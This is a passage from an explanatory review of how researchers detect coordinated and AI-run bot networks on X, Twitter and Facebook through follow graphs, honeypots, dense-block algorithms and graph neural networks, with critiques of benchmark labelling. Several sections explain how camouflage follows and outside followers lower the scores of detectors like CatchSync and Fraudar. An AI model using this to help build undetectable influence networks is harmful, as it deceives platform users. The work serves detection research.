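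Follower counts are available for one network from the 2024 American election. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) found at least 686 accounts that used a language model to write replies, mostly in support of Republican candidates. The operator had switched from OpenAI's model to Dolphin, which has fewer restrictions, but Dolphin's posts often included its name and sometimes its instructions. Yang and Menczer had expected later operators to filter out such slips.

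These accounts had an average of 23.8 followers, and Linvill and Warren thought the great majority were fake. They didn't establish whether the fake followers belonged to the same network or came from elsewhere, such as a seller. Even if every follower was one of the 686 accounts, the network's density would have been about 3.5%. The operator had little need for followers because the accounts only replied to other people's posts, and readers of those posts could see the replies.

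Two Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 relied even less on followers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes X accounts that criticised American data centres, tariffs and OpenAI itself. One set of accounts, all created in late 2025, had few or no followers. OpenAI connected accounts through reposts and through quotes of the same post within a few hours, and published no follow graph. Its strongest evidence of intent is a work report that one group of operators had asked ChatGPT to edit. The report, about Facebook, recommended having accounts interact to amplify messages while still looking organic. It also recommended keeping the accounts' operations separate so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. These aims conflict because every interaction leaves a trace that connects the accounts.

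In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that X named none of the accounts. Darren Linvill searched an archive of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, a hashtag that was visible in X's screenshots and that OpenAI had reported two months earlier. He found at least 59 accounts with no engagement, and thought X had probably suspended them before they could gain a following. X has the complete follow graph for all 200,000 accounts, but outsiders can't examine it without knowing which accounts to look at.

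Much more follow data exists for a network that nobody has shown to be AI-run. *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* (Voltsichina and van der Noordaa, 2026) traces fake accounts, many of them in Nigeria, that had promoted far-right content around the Dutch election of October 2025. Before the Hungarian election of April 2026, some of the same accounts were following small accounts that supported Viktor Orbán or Russia. The researchers counted 1,770 followers in West Africa or Asia, including 1,040 in Nigeria, across 21 such Hungarian accounts.

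Unlike in the fox8 botnet, the follows here mainly served to promote other people's accounts. Many of the fake accounts followed thousands of accounts but had few followers. In one batch from Hong Kong, 20 accounts had the same biography, had never posted and followed between 1,400 and 3,900 accounts each.

Voltsichina and van der Noordaa also found that about one in six followers of the 21 Hungarian accounts followed at least two of them. That overlap is weak evidence of coordination, since people who share a political view often follow the same accounts, as the researchers acknowledge. The locations and the copied biographies are harder to explain that way. The researchers had also collected data on whom the 21 accounts followed, so they could have checked how many of the 21 followed the fakes back, but they published no count of mutual links.

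## Honeypot tests of follow-back accounts

The fox8 data couldn't show how many of the bots' outside followers were following them back. Researchers can measure follow-backs directly with a honeypot account, set up to record who follows it or follows it back. For *#TeamFollowBack*, Elmas and colleagues used such accounts to follow nearly 10,800 Twitter users.

Each of the five honeypots had a random string for a name and no photograph, description or tweets, so its profile gave nobody a reason to follow it. With no political content in the profiles, shared politics could not explain a follow-back either. It had nearly tripled follow-backs in the experiment by Mosleh and colleagues.

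The researchers first targeted 4,246 users chosen at random from people who had tweeted in the first half of 2020, and 142 of them (3.34%) followed back. This rate applies to fairly active users, because the researchers drew them from a 1% sample of tweets, where people who rarely tweet seldom appear.

The researchers then picked 15 of the 142 at random and followed some of their followers. In two rounds, 36% and 39.9% followed back. The paper gives a combined total of 2,564 follow-backs from 6,546 follows (39%), although the two rounds add up to 2,479 (38%). With either total, follow-backs were more than eleven times as common as in the random sample.

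The honeypots changed during the study, which may explain a little of that gap. By the end, they averaged about 550 followers each and followed more than 2,000 accounts. Later targets therefore saw an account that already had followers and seemed to trade follows. The researchers acknowledge that the followers may have added some credibility, but expect the blank profiles mattered more.

A single follow-back is also weak evidence that an account routinely returns follows. A follow-back account returns almost every follow, but Elmas and colleagues classified each account by its response to just one. Someone who returns a third of all follows therefore had a one-in-three chance of being classified as a follow-back account. Cornelissen, Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Deploying South African Social Honeypots on Twitter*, argue that honeypots find candidates for further investigation but can't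 confirm that they are bots. They cite an earlier experiment in which 20 honeypots attracted 300 accounts, of which only 90 proved to be automated.

### The "DO NOT FOLLOW BACK" accounts

Elmas and colleagues used their "DO NOT FOLLOW BACK" accounts to follow 2,628 of the 2,759 follow-back accounts again. These accounts had a stop sign as the profile picture and a description asking everyone except malicious bots not to follow. Even so, 1,156 of the 2,628 (44%) followed back. The researchers suggest that nearly half of the follow-back accounts may be automating their follows.

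This reading assumes that people notice the warning. Twitter's website and app show a new follower's name and description, but someone who returns dozens of follows in one sitting may not read them. The study also lacks a comparison with a second follow from an unlabelled blank account, so it can't show how many people the warning deterred. Errors are also possible in the other direction, since a bot might not respond if it had reached a follow limit or its operator had switched it off.

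In *Paying for Likes?* (2014), De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues created empty Facebook pages whose description asked visitors not to like them because they weren't real. They promoted five of the pages through Facebook's own advertising, at up to $6 a day each, and still received 1,769 likes. They had expected few or none, according to the extended version, *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2017).

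Those likes could have come from careless people or fake accounts, so the experiment, like the Twitter test, leaves it uncertain who ignores a warning. The users who responded to the advertisements had liked far more pages than typical Facebook users, much as accounts from paid "like farms" had, but De Cristofaro and colleagues found no direct evidence that the likes came from such farms.

Response times don't show whether an account is automated either. The median follow-back took about 7.7 hours, and only 10% arrived within five minutes. A simple bot would respond at once, but an operator can add a delay or run the program once a day. Before the warning, the median was roughly eight hours both for accounts that later ignored it and for those that heeded it. Times varied less among the accounts that ignored it, three-quarters of which had followed back within 29 hours, compared with 56 hours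 for the others.

Elmas and colleagues concluded that automated and manual follow-back accounts usually behave alike. The two groups were similar in age, but the accounts that ignored the warning had more overlap between their follower and followed lists (0.89 against 0.78) and had gained followers almost twice as fast (a median of 1,190 a year against 616). Automation could explain these differences, but they would also appear if the warning had separated people who return every follow from people who are more selective.

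### Twelve communities

A community detection algorithm divided the accounts into 12 groups, the smallest with 133 members. The researchers named each group after the country most of its members seemed to come from. The share of members who had followed a blank honeypot back ranged from 10% to 62% across the groups.

In the Japanese community, most members followed back. Many advertised account promotion services, and their favourite hashtags included "MutualFollow" and "FollowBack100". Some also used automation tools: 74 accounts had posted at least one tweet through twittbot.net, and others had used similar tools. Software therefore wrote or scheduled some posts, but this doesn't show that it managed the follows.

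The Turkish community supported President Erdoğan and his party. Its members found each other through a hashtag meaning "nationalist accounts are together". Elmas and colleagues suggest that the community may continue the work of a network linked to the party's youth wing, whose accounts Twitter removed in 2020. They base this on the two groups' similar use of polarising pro-government hashtags. Real supporters could also have adopted those hashtags, so the similarity doesn't establish common control.

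The Indonesian community comes closest to a botnet. Many of its accounts only retweeted others or posted viral videos with lists of accounts to follow. Two-thirds of its follow-back accounts ignored the warning, and the account they promoted most belonged to an Indonesian politician. But the researchers had no evidence of who ran the accounts, and people who join a follow-back scheme might behave the same way.

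In the Korean community of BTS fans, at most 14% of members followed a blank honeypot back, yet at least 97% of the links among members were mutual. Ordinary users also have many mutual links, so high reciprocity within a community isn't enough to identify follow-back accounts.

The Thai community was the only one with lower reciprocity, at 56%. Its core accounts followed each other and also followed outlying accounts, which followed nobody in the community. The researchers suspected that the core was supplying fake followers, but fans following a celebrity would produce the same pattern.

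The communities also responded very differently to the warning. The researchers had written it in English, Japanese, Persian and Indonesian, so some communities had no version in their main language:

| Community | Warning available in main language? | Follow-back accounts that ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani | No | 71% |
| Russian | No | 69% |
| Indonesian | Yes | 66.5% |
| Turkish | No | 61% |
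| Japanese | Yes | almost half |
| Iranian | Yes | 28% |
| Thai | No | 28% |
| Greek | No | 24% |
| Korean | No | 2% |

Three of the four highest rates came from communities without a version of the warning in their main language, so some people may not have understood it. However, the stop sign needed no translation, and the low Greek and Korean rates show that language can't be the whole explanation.

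Two possible signs of automation, responding quickly and ignoring the warning, conflicted in the Iranian results. The Iranian accounts were the most likely to respond within five minutes; 120 of them (24%) did, compared with 7% in the Japanese community. But the Japanese accounts were much more likely to ignore the warning. Either some fast Iranian accounts belonged to people who were online at the time, or some bots had stopped or could filter out the warning accounts.

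A honeypot test also can't show why an account follows back. One possible motive is money, because X began sharing advertising revenue with some users in July 2023. In *Impression Zombies*, Uehara and Murayama (2026) studied accounts that post irrelevant replies to popular Japanese posts to gain views. "Follow back" was the two-word profile phrase that most strongly distinguished these accounts from other users. The researchers infer that the accounts want enough followers to qualify for payments or to reach more people.

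English phrases stood out so strongly partly because Uehara and Murayama treated a profile in a language other than Japanese as a sign of an Impression Zombie. A clue that depends less on this labelling is that 32% of the Impression Zombies followed nearly as many accounts as followed them, compared with 15% of other users. Uehara and Murayama also think people helped run the accounts, because posting followed regular daily and weekly patterns, though a scheduled program could produce those too.

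### Popularity, suspensions and detection

The follow-back accounts that Elmas and colleagues studied were newer than the other accounts but had more followers, with a median of 3,222 compared with 785. But 85% of the follow-back accounts had no more than 10,000 followers, so the strategy seems better at producing moderately popular accounts than very popular ones. Some accounts may also have stopped following back once they became popular, in which case the honeypots would not have detected them.

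Their last 200 tweets had received a median total of 356 likes and retweets, or fewer than two per tweet, compared with 141 for the others. Engagement was higher in communities where more members followed back, and the researchers suggest that these communities may trade likes and retweets as well as follows. The extra engagement is therefore weak evidence that anyone outside the community was paying attention.

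By July 2023, Twitter had suspended 176 of the follow-back accounts. The paper gives this as both 6.3% and 6.7%, apparently because it uses two different totals. Twitter had suspended 4.3% of the users in the random sample who hadn't followed back. The suspension rate for accounts that ignored the warning was 7.4%, only slightly higher than for follow-back accounts in general. Twitter's rules banned this way of gaining followers, but very few of the accounts had been suspended for any reason.

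Elmas and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which accounts had followed back, and measured each one's precision and recall. The mixed test used 500 follow-back accounts and 500 others, while the balanced test gave every community equal weight:

| Information used | Mixed test: precision | Mixed test: recall | Balanced test: precision | Balanced test: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
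| Profile and tweets | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Profile, tweets, r_in and r_out | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Neural network that also reads the follow graph | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Adding r_in and r_out, the shares of an account's followers and followed accounts that are mutual, more than doubled recall in both tests. An account's own links therefore help predict whether it will follow a stranger back. The neural network found more of the follow-back accounts in the mixed test, where large communities dominated, but its recall fell from 70% to 21% when every community counted equally.

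These figures would look worse among ordinary users, because half of the accounts in each test were follow-back accounts. In the third row, a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.53 imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 12% of the other accounts. If only 3.34% of users follow back, as in the random sample, the precision at those error rates would be

(0.0334 × 0.53)/(0.0334 × 0.53 + 0.9666 × 0.116) ≈ 0.14.

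About six in seven flags would then be mistakes. The true share could be lower, since most of the tested accounts came from networks around known follow-back accounts, and random users may be easier to tell apart from follow-back accounts.

Researchers can test a flagged account by following it to see whether it follows back, but this has become harder. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes a plan to follow 20,000 X users because X's data service for researchers no longer supplied follower lists. X limited each of the researchers' accounts to 5,000 follows until others followed it back, and it froze several of the accounts.

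### Follow trains

A follow train is a post that lists accounts for others to follow. The person who posts it is called the conductor, and the listed accounts are called riders. Follow trains are openly coordinated, and they can work without bots.

Torres-Lugo, Yang and Menczer (2020), in *The Manufacture of Partisan Echo Chambers by Follow Train Abuse on Twitter*, studied follow trains among supporters of Donald Trump. They started from one prominent conductor and traced the accounts listed in its trains, then the accounts listed in those riders' own trains, and so on. The resulting network had 182 conductors and 8,126 riders.

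The trains may help riders get around Twitter's limit on following. Once an account followed 5,000 others, it could follow more only if it had a similar number of followers. The followers riders gain from trains let them keep following more accounts, which would explain why their ratios of accounts followed to followers clustered around one.

Torres-Lugo and colleagues examined 394 riders and reported that their daily follower growth rose about sixfold after a train listed them. This probably overstates the effect of a single train. The researchers calculated earlier growth by dividing an account's followers by its age, so years of inactivity would lower the figure. For example, an account might gain one follower a day for years, then six a day once it starts trading follows. A month later, its growth would appear to rise almost sixfold after a new train, even if that train had no effect.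 The riders had also appeared in many trains, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one train.

In a random sample of pairs of conductors, at least one account followed the other in 50.3% of pairs, compared with 8.2% for riders and 2.8% for a comparison group of Trump supporters. The researchers had selected the comparison group by the hashtags in their profiles.

The last figure can serve as a baseline for the fox8 botnet, which had a density of 1.2%. The comparison group's density was 2.8% if every link was mutual and 1.4% if none were, so in either case these supporters were more densely linked to each other than the fox8 bots.

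Some train accounts may have been automated. A bot detection tool gave 39.4% of conductors a score in the bot-like half of its scale, compared with 12.0% of riders and 5.3% of the comparison group. These scores are estimates and don't confirm that software ran the accounts. By January 2021, Twitter had suspended 22.6% of conductors and 14.8% of riders. The suspension rate was 24% among people who had played a harmless game of tagging friends, so taking part in trains doesn't seem to have raised the risk of suspension.

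Elmas and colleagues counted a post as a train if it listed at least five accounts, and they found trains in several of the political communities they studied. The average Pakistani account had appeared in 13 trains, and the average Turkish or Indonesian account in 5.5. They found none in the Japanese and Iranian communities, although many members followed back. Those members may have used hashtags and automated tools instead.

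### Honeypots that bought followers

Other researchers bought followers for their honeypots instead of seeking follow-backs. Because the sellers supplied the accounts, a purchase gives better evidence of common control than a follow-back does.

In *The Many Faces of Link Fraud*, Shah, Lamba and colleagues (2017) bought about 1,000 followers for each of 16 new Twitter accounts. They tested eight services, using two accounts for each. Four were "premium", and needed only a username and payment. The other four were "freemium", and also gave free followers to people who handed over their Twitter passwords. The service could then make those people's accounts follow each other and its paying customers.

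| | Premium services | Freemium services |
|---|---|---|
| Likely source of followers | Mostly invented accounts | Mostly real users' accounts |
| Density of honeypots and their followers | 0.03% to 0.2% | 6.1% to 6.8% |
| Links that were mutual | None | About 41% |
| Shape of the network | Two overlapping stars | Dense cluster |

The premium followers rarely followed each other, so a detector looking for clusters of mutual links would have missed them. They did follow some of the same customers. Of all the possible links from these followers to the accounts that any of them followed, 1.2% to 1.4% existed, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% for freemium followers.

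Some sellers controlled far more accounts than they used for a single order. Devumi, a premium service, sent about 1,360 followers to each of its two honeypots, and only 2.4% of them followed both. If the service chose followers at random, it must have controlled roughly 56,000 accounts. Fastfollowerz, another premium service, sent almost the same accounts to both honeypots.

Real people can be part of a coordinated network without running it. On a freemium account, a person may write the tweets while the service controls some of the follows. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest removing the fake links as an alternative to suspending the accounts. The four freemium services shared most of their accounts, with overlaps of 63% to 69%, so treating each service's followers as a separate botnet would count many accounts more than once.

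Customers of free follower services can be hard to recognise from their profiles. *The Follower Count Fallacy* compares 38,791 of them with 127,922 random Twitter users and finds that the two groups have similar follower counts, following counts and ratios between those counts. Repeated observation over a week revealed more, because many customers gained followers in bursts or kept unfollowing and refollowing accounts.

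Facebook like farms also built different kinds of network. De Cristofaro and colleagues found 540 friendships involving the 621 users who liked a page through BoostLikes, but only 50 involving SocialFormula's 1,644 users. Many users hid their friend lists, so the true numbers may have been higher. BoostLikes, whose accounts were more densely connected, also delivered its likes gradually, which looked more natural than SocialFormula's bursts.

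Even clear evidence that an account's followers were bought doesn't show that its owner bought them. *Followers or Phantoms?* (2014) explains that a buyer needs only a username to send followers to any Twitter account, and mentions hoaxers who sent 75,000 fake followers to a news website.

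## Tests of detectors that read the follow graph

A detector that reads the follow graph can check millions of accounts without contacting any of them, whereas a honeypot can test only the accounts it follows. Unlike most Sybil defences, such a detector also doesn't need a list of trusted accounts to start from. Some of these detectors look for follow patterns that real people seldom produce, while others learn from labelled examples.

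### Synchronised following

Accounts used to sell follows all follow the seller's customers, who often resemble each other in the graph. In *CatchSync* (2014), Jiang, Cui and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step test.

CatchSync first places every followed account on a grid by its follower count and its authority score, which is high if its followers follow other accounts with high scores. The grid lines fall at powers of two, so accounts with 1,100 and 1,900 followers may share a cell.

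The second step measures where each follower's choices land. If p is the share of an account's follows that go to a given cell, and q is the share of all accounts in that cell, then

synchronicity = Σ p² and normality = Σ p × q,

where the sums run over all the cells. An account that follows 20 others in a single cell has a synchronicity of 1. If the 20 are in different cells, it is only 0.05. High synchronicity means little if most ordinary accounts are in the same cell, so CatchSync also takes normality into account.

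Each level of normality has a lowest possible synchronicity. In the last step, CatchSync measures how far each account's synchronicity is above that minimum and flags accounts whose distance is more than three standard deviations above the average. It then flags followed accounts if an unusually large share of their followers is suspect.

If 200 bots all follow each other, they all have the same follower count and authority score, so they share a cell and each has a synchronicity of 1. The fox8 bots would have been much harder to detect because only about 13 of the 140 accounts each bot followed were other fox8 bots. Even if all 13 were in one cell, they would add only (13.4/140.4)² ≈ 0.009 to the bot's synchronicity.

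Camouflage (follows that make a fake account look normal) has a similar effect. If half of a bot's 20 follows go to accounts in ten other cells, its synchronicity falls from 1 to 0.275. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of camouflage by adding 31,000 fake followers to an artificial network of about 3 million accounts. CatchSync's accuracy was 95.6% without camouflage, 76.4% when half of each fake's follows went to random accounts, and 79.2% when half went to popular ones. The best competing method scored 52.5% and 43.3% in the two camouflage tests. However, only about 1% of the accounts were fake, so a method that flagged nobody would have been about 99% accurate by the usual definition. CatchSync did better than the competing methods under camouflage, but these scores don't show how many fakes it would catch in practice.

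The researchers tested CatchSync on real data from the same 2009 crawl of Twitter that Yan used. Five student volunteers labelled 1,000 accounts, half of which CatchSync had flagged, and judged 173 of the 1,000 suspicious. The volunteers therefore considered at most 35% of the flagged accounts suspicious. The published accuracy is 75.1%, but with 500 flagged accounts it could not have exceeded 67.3%, so the researchers may have used a different cut-off for that figure.

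CatchSync also flagged a group of 3 million Twitter accounts that each followed exactly 20 accounts from the same small set. Some had names such as @Buy_AB22, which suggests that a script created them. But if a platform offers every newcomer the same list of 20 accounts to follow, real people who accept it will produce the same pattern.

### Dense blocks and camouflage

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, looked for groups of accounts that follow the same targets unusually often. Their method, Fraudar, lists every account twice, once as a follower and once as an account others can follow. A block is any set of entries from the two lists. Its score is

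total weight of the follows inside the block ÷ number of entries in the block,

where a follow to an account with d followers has a weight of 1/ln(d + 5). Follows to celebrities therefore count for little. The method starts with all the entries and repeatedly removes the one that contributes least weight. It then returns the highest-scoring block it passed through, which is guaranteed to have at least half the best possible score.

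In a group of ten bots that all follow each other, each bot has nine followers, so each of the 90 follows has a weight of 1/ln(14) ≈ 0.379. The table shows what happens if each bot also follows five celebrities with a million followers each, or instead gains 200 outside followers.

| Block | Follows inside | Total weight | Entries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bots before any camouflage | 90 | 34.1 | 20 | 1.71 |
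| Ten bots after following the celebrities | 90 | 34.1 | 20 | 1.71 |
| Ten bots and the five celebrities | 140 | 37.7 | 25 | 1.51 |
| Ten bots with 200 outside followers each | 90 | 16.8 | 20 | 0.84 |

Following celebrities doesn't change the bots' score, because a follow's weight depends only on how many followers its target has. Fraudar would also leave the celebrities out of the block, since including them lowers the score. Conductance is easier to manipulate, and the same follows raise it from 0 to 0.22.

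Outside followers are harder to get but a better disguise, and in this example they halve the Fraudar score.

Hooi and colleagues ran Fraudar on the 2009 Twitter crawl. It returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts, in which 68% of all possible follows existed. They then drew a random sample from both groups and mixed in accounts that Fraudar had not flagged. The labellers saw each account's profile and tweets but didn't know whether Fraudar had flagged it.

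| Group | Accounts examined | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Followers in the block | 125 | 57% |
| Followed accounts in the block | 125 | 40% |
| Unflagged accounts with similar follower counts | 100 | 25% |
| Random unflagged accounts | 100 | 12% |

At least 41% of the sampled followers had advertised TweepMe or TweeterGetter, two services that sold followers, while almost none of the unflagged accounts had. This is good evidence of organised follower-buying in the block, but not that every member took part, since 43% of the sampled followers showed no sign of fraud. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Algorithm Detects Online Fraudsters* quotes the team as saying, "We're not identifying anything criminal here".

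Christos Faloutsos, one of the researchers, told the Pittsburgh radio station WESA that it is "near impossible to have 1,000 people follow exactly the same hundred targets" (WESA's *CMU developed algorithm detects fake Twitter accounts Yelp reviews*). That is reasonable if people choose independently whom to follow, but members of a follow-back community follow each other by agreement. The 100,000 social capitalists that Ghosh and colleagues found on Twitter in 2009 had about 181 million follows among themselves. If each account in either group had 10,000 followers, the social capitalists would have a Fraudar score of about 98, and the block that Fraudar returned would score about 154. The fox8 botnet's score, calculated from its averages, is only about 1.6.

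Fraudar could therefore rank a large community of mostly real people far above a botnet like fox8. Hooi and colleagues note that a network's densest normal blocks largely determine how much fraud can go undetected in it. In their tests with fake reviews added to Amazon data, Fraudar's F1 score was above 0.95 when the fake block's density was at least 4%, whereas fox8's density was 1.2%.

### The timing of follows

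A single copy of the follow graph doesn't show when accounts followed each other or which links have since disappeared. In *Investigating Coordinated 'Social' Targeting of High-Profile Twitter Accounts*, Heidenreich, Mujib and Williams (2020) recorded the follower counts of politicians, celebrities and organisations about once a second and found two odd patterns. In a "spike", the count jumped or dropped and immediately returned to its earlier level. In a "sawtooth", it dropped suddenly and did not recover.

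Donald Trump's account had 608 spikes a day, averaging 7,422 new followers each. If these were real follows, about 4.5 million a day appeared and vanished almost at once. A server that briefly reported an outdated count would produce the same pattern without anyone following or unfollowing. The researchers considered similar explanations, including mass deletions by Twitter, but did not settle on a cause.

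They also downloaded each account's 10,000 most recent followers about every three hours, to look for users who kept unfollowing and refollowing. Joe Biden had about 1.4 million of these "circulating" followers, who accounted for 4.7 million refollows in about 110 days. But some of these refollows may not have happened. Bill Weld, who had only about 90,000 followers, appeared to have 13,496 circulating followers who had refollowed him about 175 times each. The researchers acknowledge that Twitter's lists were not always in the right order. Users near the 10,000th place could drop off the list and reappear without unfollowing or refollowing, which inflated the counts for small accounts.

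Another clue came from account numbers, which Twitter assigns in increasing order. About 2 million of the recent followers had account numbers of eight digits or fewer, so they had joined by December 2009. Many old accounts had also started tweeting again after at least a year of silence, with a peak on 21–23 March 2020. Heidenreich and colleagues suspected that someone had hijacked or bought old accounts, but the peak coincided with the first American lockdowns, when real people may have returned to Twitter.

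The study had no accounts known to be bots or people, so it can't show how many bots this kind of monitoring would catch or how often it would flag real users. A stronger test would record individual follows and unfollows, which a platform can do. Bots that follow strangers and drop those who don't follow back would show up clearly in these records, although people who trade follows by hand often do the same.

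### Neural networks that read follow links

A graph neural network classifies an account from its own features and those of its neighbours. It begins by turning each account's profile, posts and other data into a list of numbers, h. It then updates the numbers for every account v:

new h(v) = f(A × h(v) + B × average h of v's followers + C × average h of the accounts v follows).

The network learns the weights A, B and C from labelled accounts, and f is a simple non-linear function. After one update, an account's numbers reflect its direct contacts, and after two, they also reflect its contacts' contacts. A final step converts the numbers into a probability that the account is a bot. BotRGCN, from 2021, was one of the first bot detectors to treat different kinds of link separately in this way.

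This design averages followers and followed accounts separately, so it doesn't directly measure reciprocity, meaning whether the same account appears on both lists. It doesn't directly measure density either. Camouflage also affects it, because 90% of the accounts a typical fox8 bot followed were outside the group and would dominate the average. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) presents a newer method, BotHP, for bots whose contacts are mostly unlike them. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) lists other successors, including BotDGT, which tracks changes in the network over time, and RoGBot, which works when follow links are scarce or missing.

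Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *TwiBot-22*, compared 35 detectors on nine datasets. Their own dataset contains a million Twitter accounts, 14% of them labelled as bots. BotRGCN had the highest accuracy on it, at 79.7%, while the best method that used no links reached 76.5%. On an older dataset, TwiBot-20, the most accurate detector was a different graph network, at 86.9%, and the best method without links reached 84.0%. The best methods that used links were therefore about three percentage points more accurate than the best that didn't, though the methods also differed in other ways.

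Removing the graph component from a single detector is a cleaner test of how much links help. BotRGCN's F1 score fell from 87.3% to 83.8% on TwiBot-20, and from 57.5% to 41.2% on TwiBot-22. RGT, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, lost 4.2 points on TwiBot-20 but only 1.7 on TwiBot-22. The benefit therefore depends on both the method and the data.

These tests may underestimate what a platform could learn from its complete graph. *TwiBot-20* (2021) reports 455,958 follow links and 229,573 accounts, or about two links per account. Such data would lack most of the mutual links around a real account.

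*ValueGraph* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores on TwiBot-22. About half the accounts in its test sample seem to have been bots, because one detector flagged nearly every account and was right 47.5% of the time. Its accuracy figures are therefore not comparable with those from 2022.

| Information used | Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | RoBERTa, a small language model | 50.7% |
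| Posts and profile text | GPT-5.4, without training on labelled accounts | 56.9% |
| Posts and profile text | RoBERTa | 63.1% |
| Posts and links | BotRGCN | 69.2% |
| Posts, profile text, account data and links | BotRGCN | 71.0% |
| Posts, profile text, account data and links | BotGAT, another graph network | 73.2% |
| The same, with moral language and reply patterns added | BotGAT | 74.7% |

Detectors that used links did better, but they also processed text differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the links. Even the best detector would raise many false alarms on an ordinary sample. If 14% of accounts were bots, as in the full dataset, about two-thirds of the accounts it flagged would belong to people.

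Other 2026 results are much higher without any follow graph. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used profiles, the order of posts and replies, and signs of AI-written text. It reported accuracies of 98.46% and 97.50% on two datasets of AI-run bots, one of them fox8-23. Three years earlier, Yang and Menczer's best method had reached an F1 score of only 0.84 on the fox8 accounts.

But fox8-23 may be an easy test. All its bots came from one botnet in 2023, while its human accounts came from four older collections. A detector could separate them partly by differences between the collections, such as the years the tweets came from. The result shows that a detector can recognise this botnet without follow links, but gives less reason to expect 98% accuracy on another one.

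### Where the labels came from

A detector's score measures how closely it agrees with the labels it is tested against. If researchers label every account in a dense cluster as a bot, a density-based detector will appear to work perfectly even if half the accounts belong to people. Suspension records can cause the same problem, because a platform may have suspended accounts partly for their follow patterns. The volunteers who labelled accounts for CatchSync treated it as a warning sign if an account was disabled, or if it followed many others but had few tweets, so their labels were not fully independent of the graph either.

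Five annotators examined each account in TwiBot-20, and the researchers treated Twitter-verified accounts as genuine. Human labelling reduces circularity, but the researchers dropped disputed cases, which leaves out accounts that are hard to judge. Detectors therefore probably score higher on TwiBot-20 than they would on a random sample.

Experts labelled only 1,000 of the million accounts in TwiBot-22. Feng and colleagues used 800 of these to train seven models, then combined the models' predictions with eight hand-written rules to label the full dataset. Three of the models (GCN, GAT and R-GCN) were graph neural networks, and BotRGCN is built on R-GCN. Testing a graph detector on TwiBot-22 therefore partly measures how well it agrees with other graph detectors.

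The rankings suggest that this mattered:

| Detector | Did this type of network help label TwiBot-22? | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGT | No | 86.9% | 74.9% |
| SimpleHGN | No | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| RGT | No | 86.6% | 76.5% |
| BotRGCN | Yes | 85.8% | 79.7% |
| GAT | Yes | 83.3% | 79.5% |
| GCN | Yes | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Three of the six detectors were of types that helped create the labels. They ranked below the other three on TwiBot-20 but above them on TwiBot-22. Six detectors are too few to rule out other explanations, such as simpler networks doing better on the larger dataset, but the pattern is a reason to distrust BotRGCN's unusually large gain from links on TwiBot-22.

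Feng and colleagues checked the final labels against the 200 expert-labelled accounts they had held back, and 90.5% agreed. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because if 14% of those accounts were bots, labelling all of them human would have given 86% agreement.

### Botnets a detector has not seen

A detector can also learn the habits of one group of bots and fail on another. Feng and colleagues divided part of TwiBot-22 into ten communities, trained detectors on one and tested them on the others. BotRGCN had the highest average accuracy, 3.66 points ahead of RGT. GAT did worse in this test than LOBO, a detector that uses no links, although GAT had been 3.8 points more accurate on the full dataset.

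The ten communities come from the same network and were labeled in the same way, so this test is easier than one on a new botnet whose operator knows how detectors work. The follow-back classifier of Elmas and colleagues also had trouble across communities. In a simulation, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Individual Mimicry*, 2026) found that graph-based detectors were much weaker against AI-run accounts with human-like networks.

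### Evidence from outside the follow graph

Signs that don't depend on follow links can greatly raise confidence that a cluster is a botnet. Suppose one in 1,000 dense clusters is a botnet, and investigators examining one cluster find three signs that are 10, 20 and 30 times as common in botnets as in real communities. If the signs are independent, the probability that the cluster is a botnet rises to about 1% after the first sign, 17% after the second and 86% after the third.

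The calculation fails if the signs have a common cause. When a band announces a tour, for example, thousands of fans may open accounts in the same week, follow each other and post the same link. Synchronised posts are especially weak evidence among mutual followers, because people who follow each other see the same posts at about the same time. Creation times depend less on the follow graph, particularly if the accounts were created within minutes of each other and only began to follow one another months later.

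Jiang and colleagues paired CatchSync with SPOT, a detector that reads tweets, and flagged any account that either method caught. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.3% on Twitter and from 69.4% to 78.5% on the Chinese network Tencent Weibo. This approach finds more kinds of fake account, but it also includes the mistakes of both methods. Flagging only accounts that both methods catch would miss more fakes but give better grounds for suspecting the accounts it flagged.

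Changes in an account's behaviour are another possible signal. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) recorded each account's posts, replies and reposts as a string of symbols, cut the string into short pieces and measured how much each piece differed from the earlier ones. Human accounts usually changed by a moderate amount. Many bots changed very little, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because their operators had given them a new purpose. Accounts in the same influence campaign tended to have similar patterns of change.

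This signal has limits too. The fox8 bots mixed posts, replies and reposts much as people did, but differed more clearly in how often they changed the kind of content they posted. Accounts in some campaigns were hard to distinguish from ordinary users discussing the same topics. Some campaigns employ real people, whose behaviour may change in ordinary ways.

Platforms can also check which accounts share devices, internet addresses or login times. Hooi and colleagues note that Fraudar could include internet addresses, and its formula lets each account start with its own suspicion score. In the example of the ten bots, adding 1 point for each bot that logs in from the same device would raise the block's score from 1.71 to 2.21, and the bots couldn't remove those points by following more celebrities.

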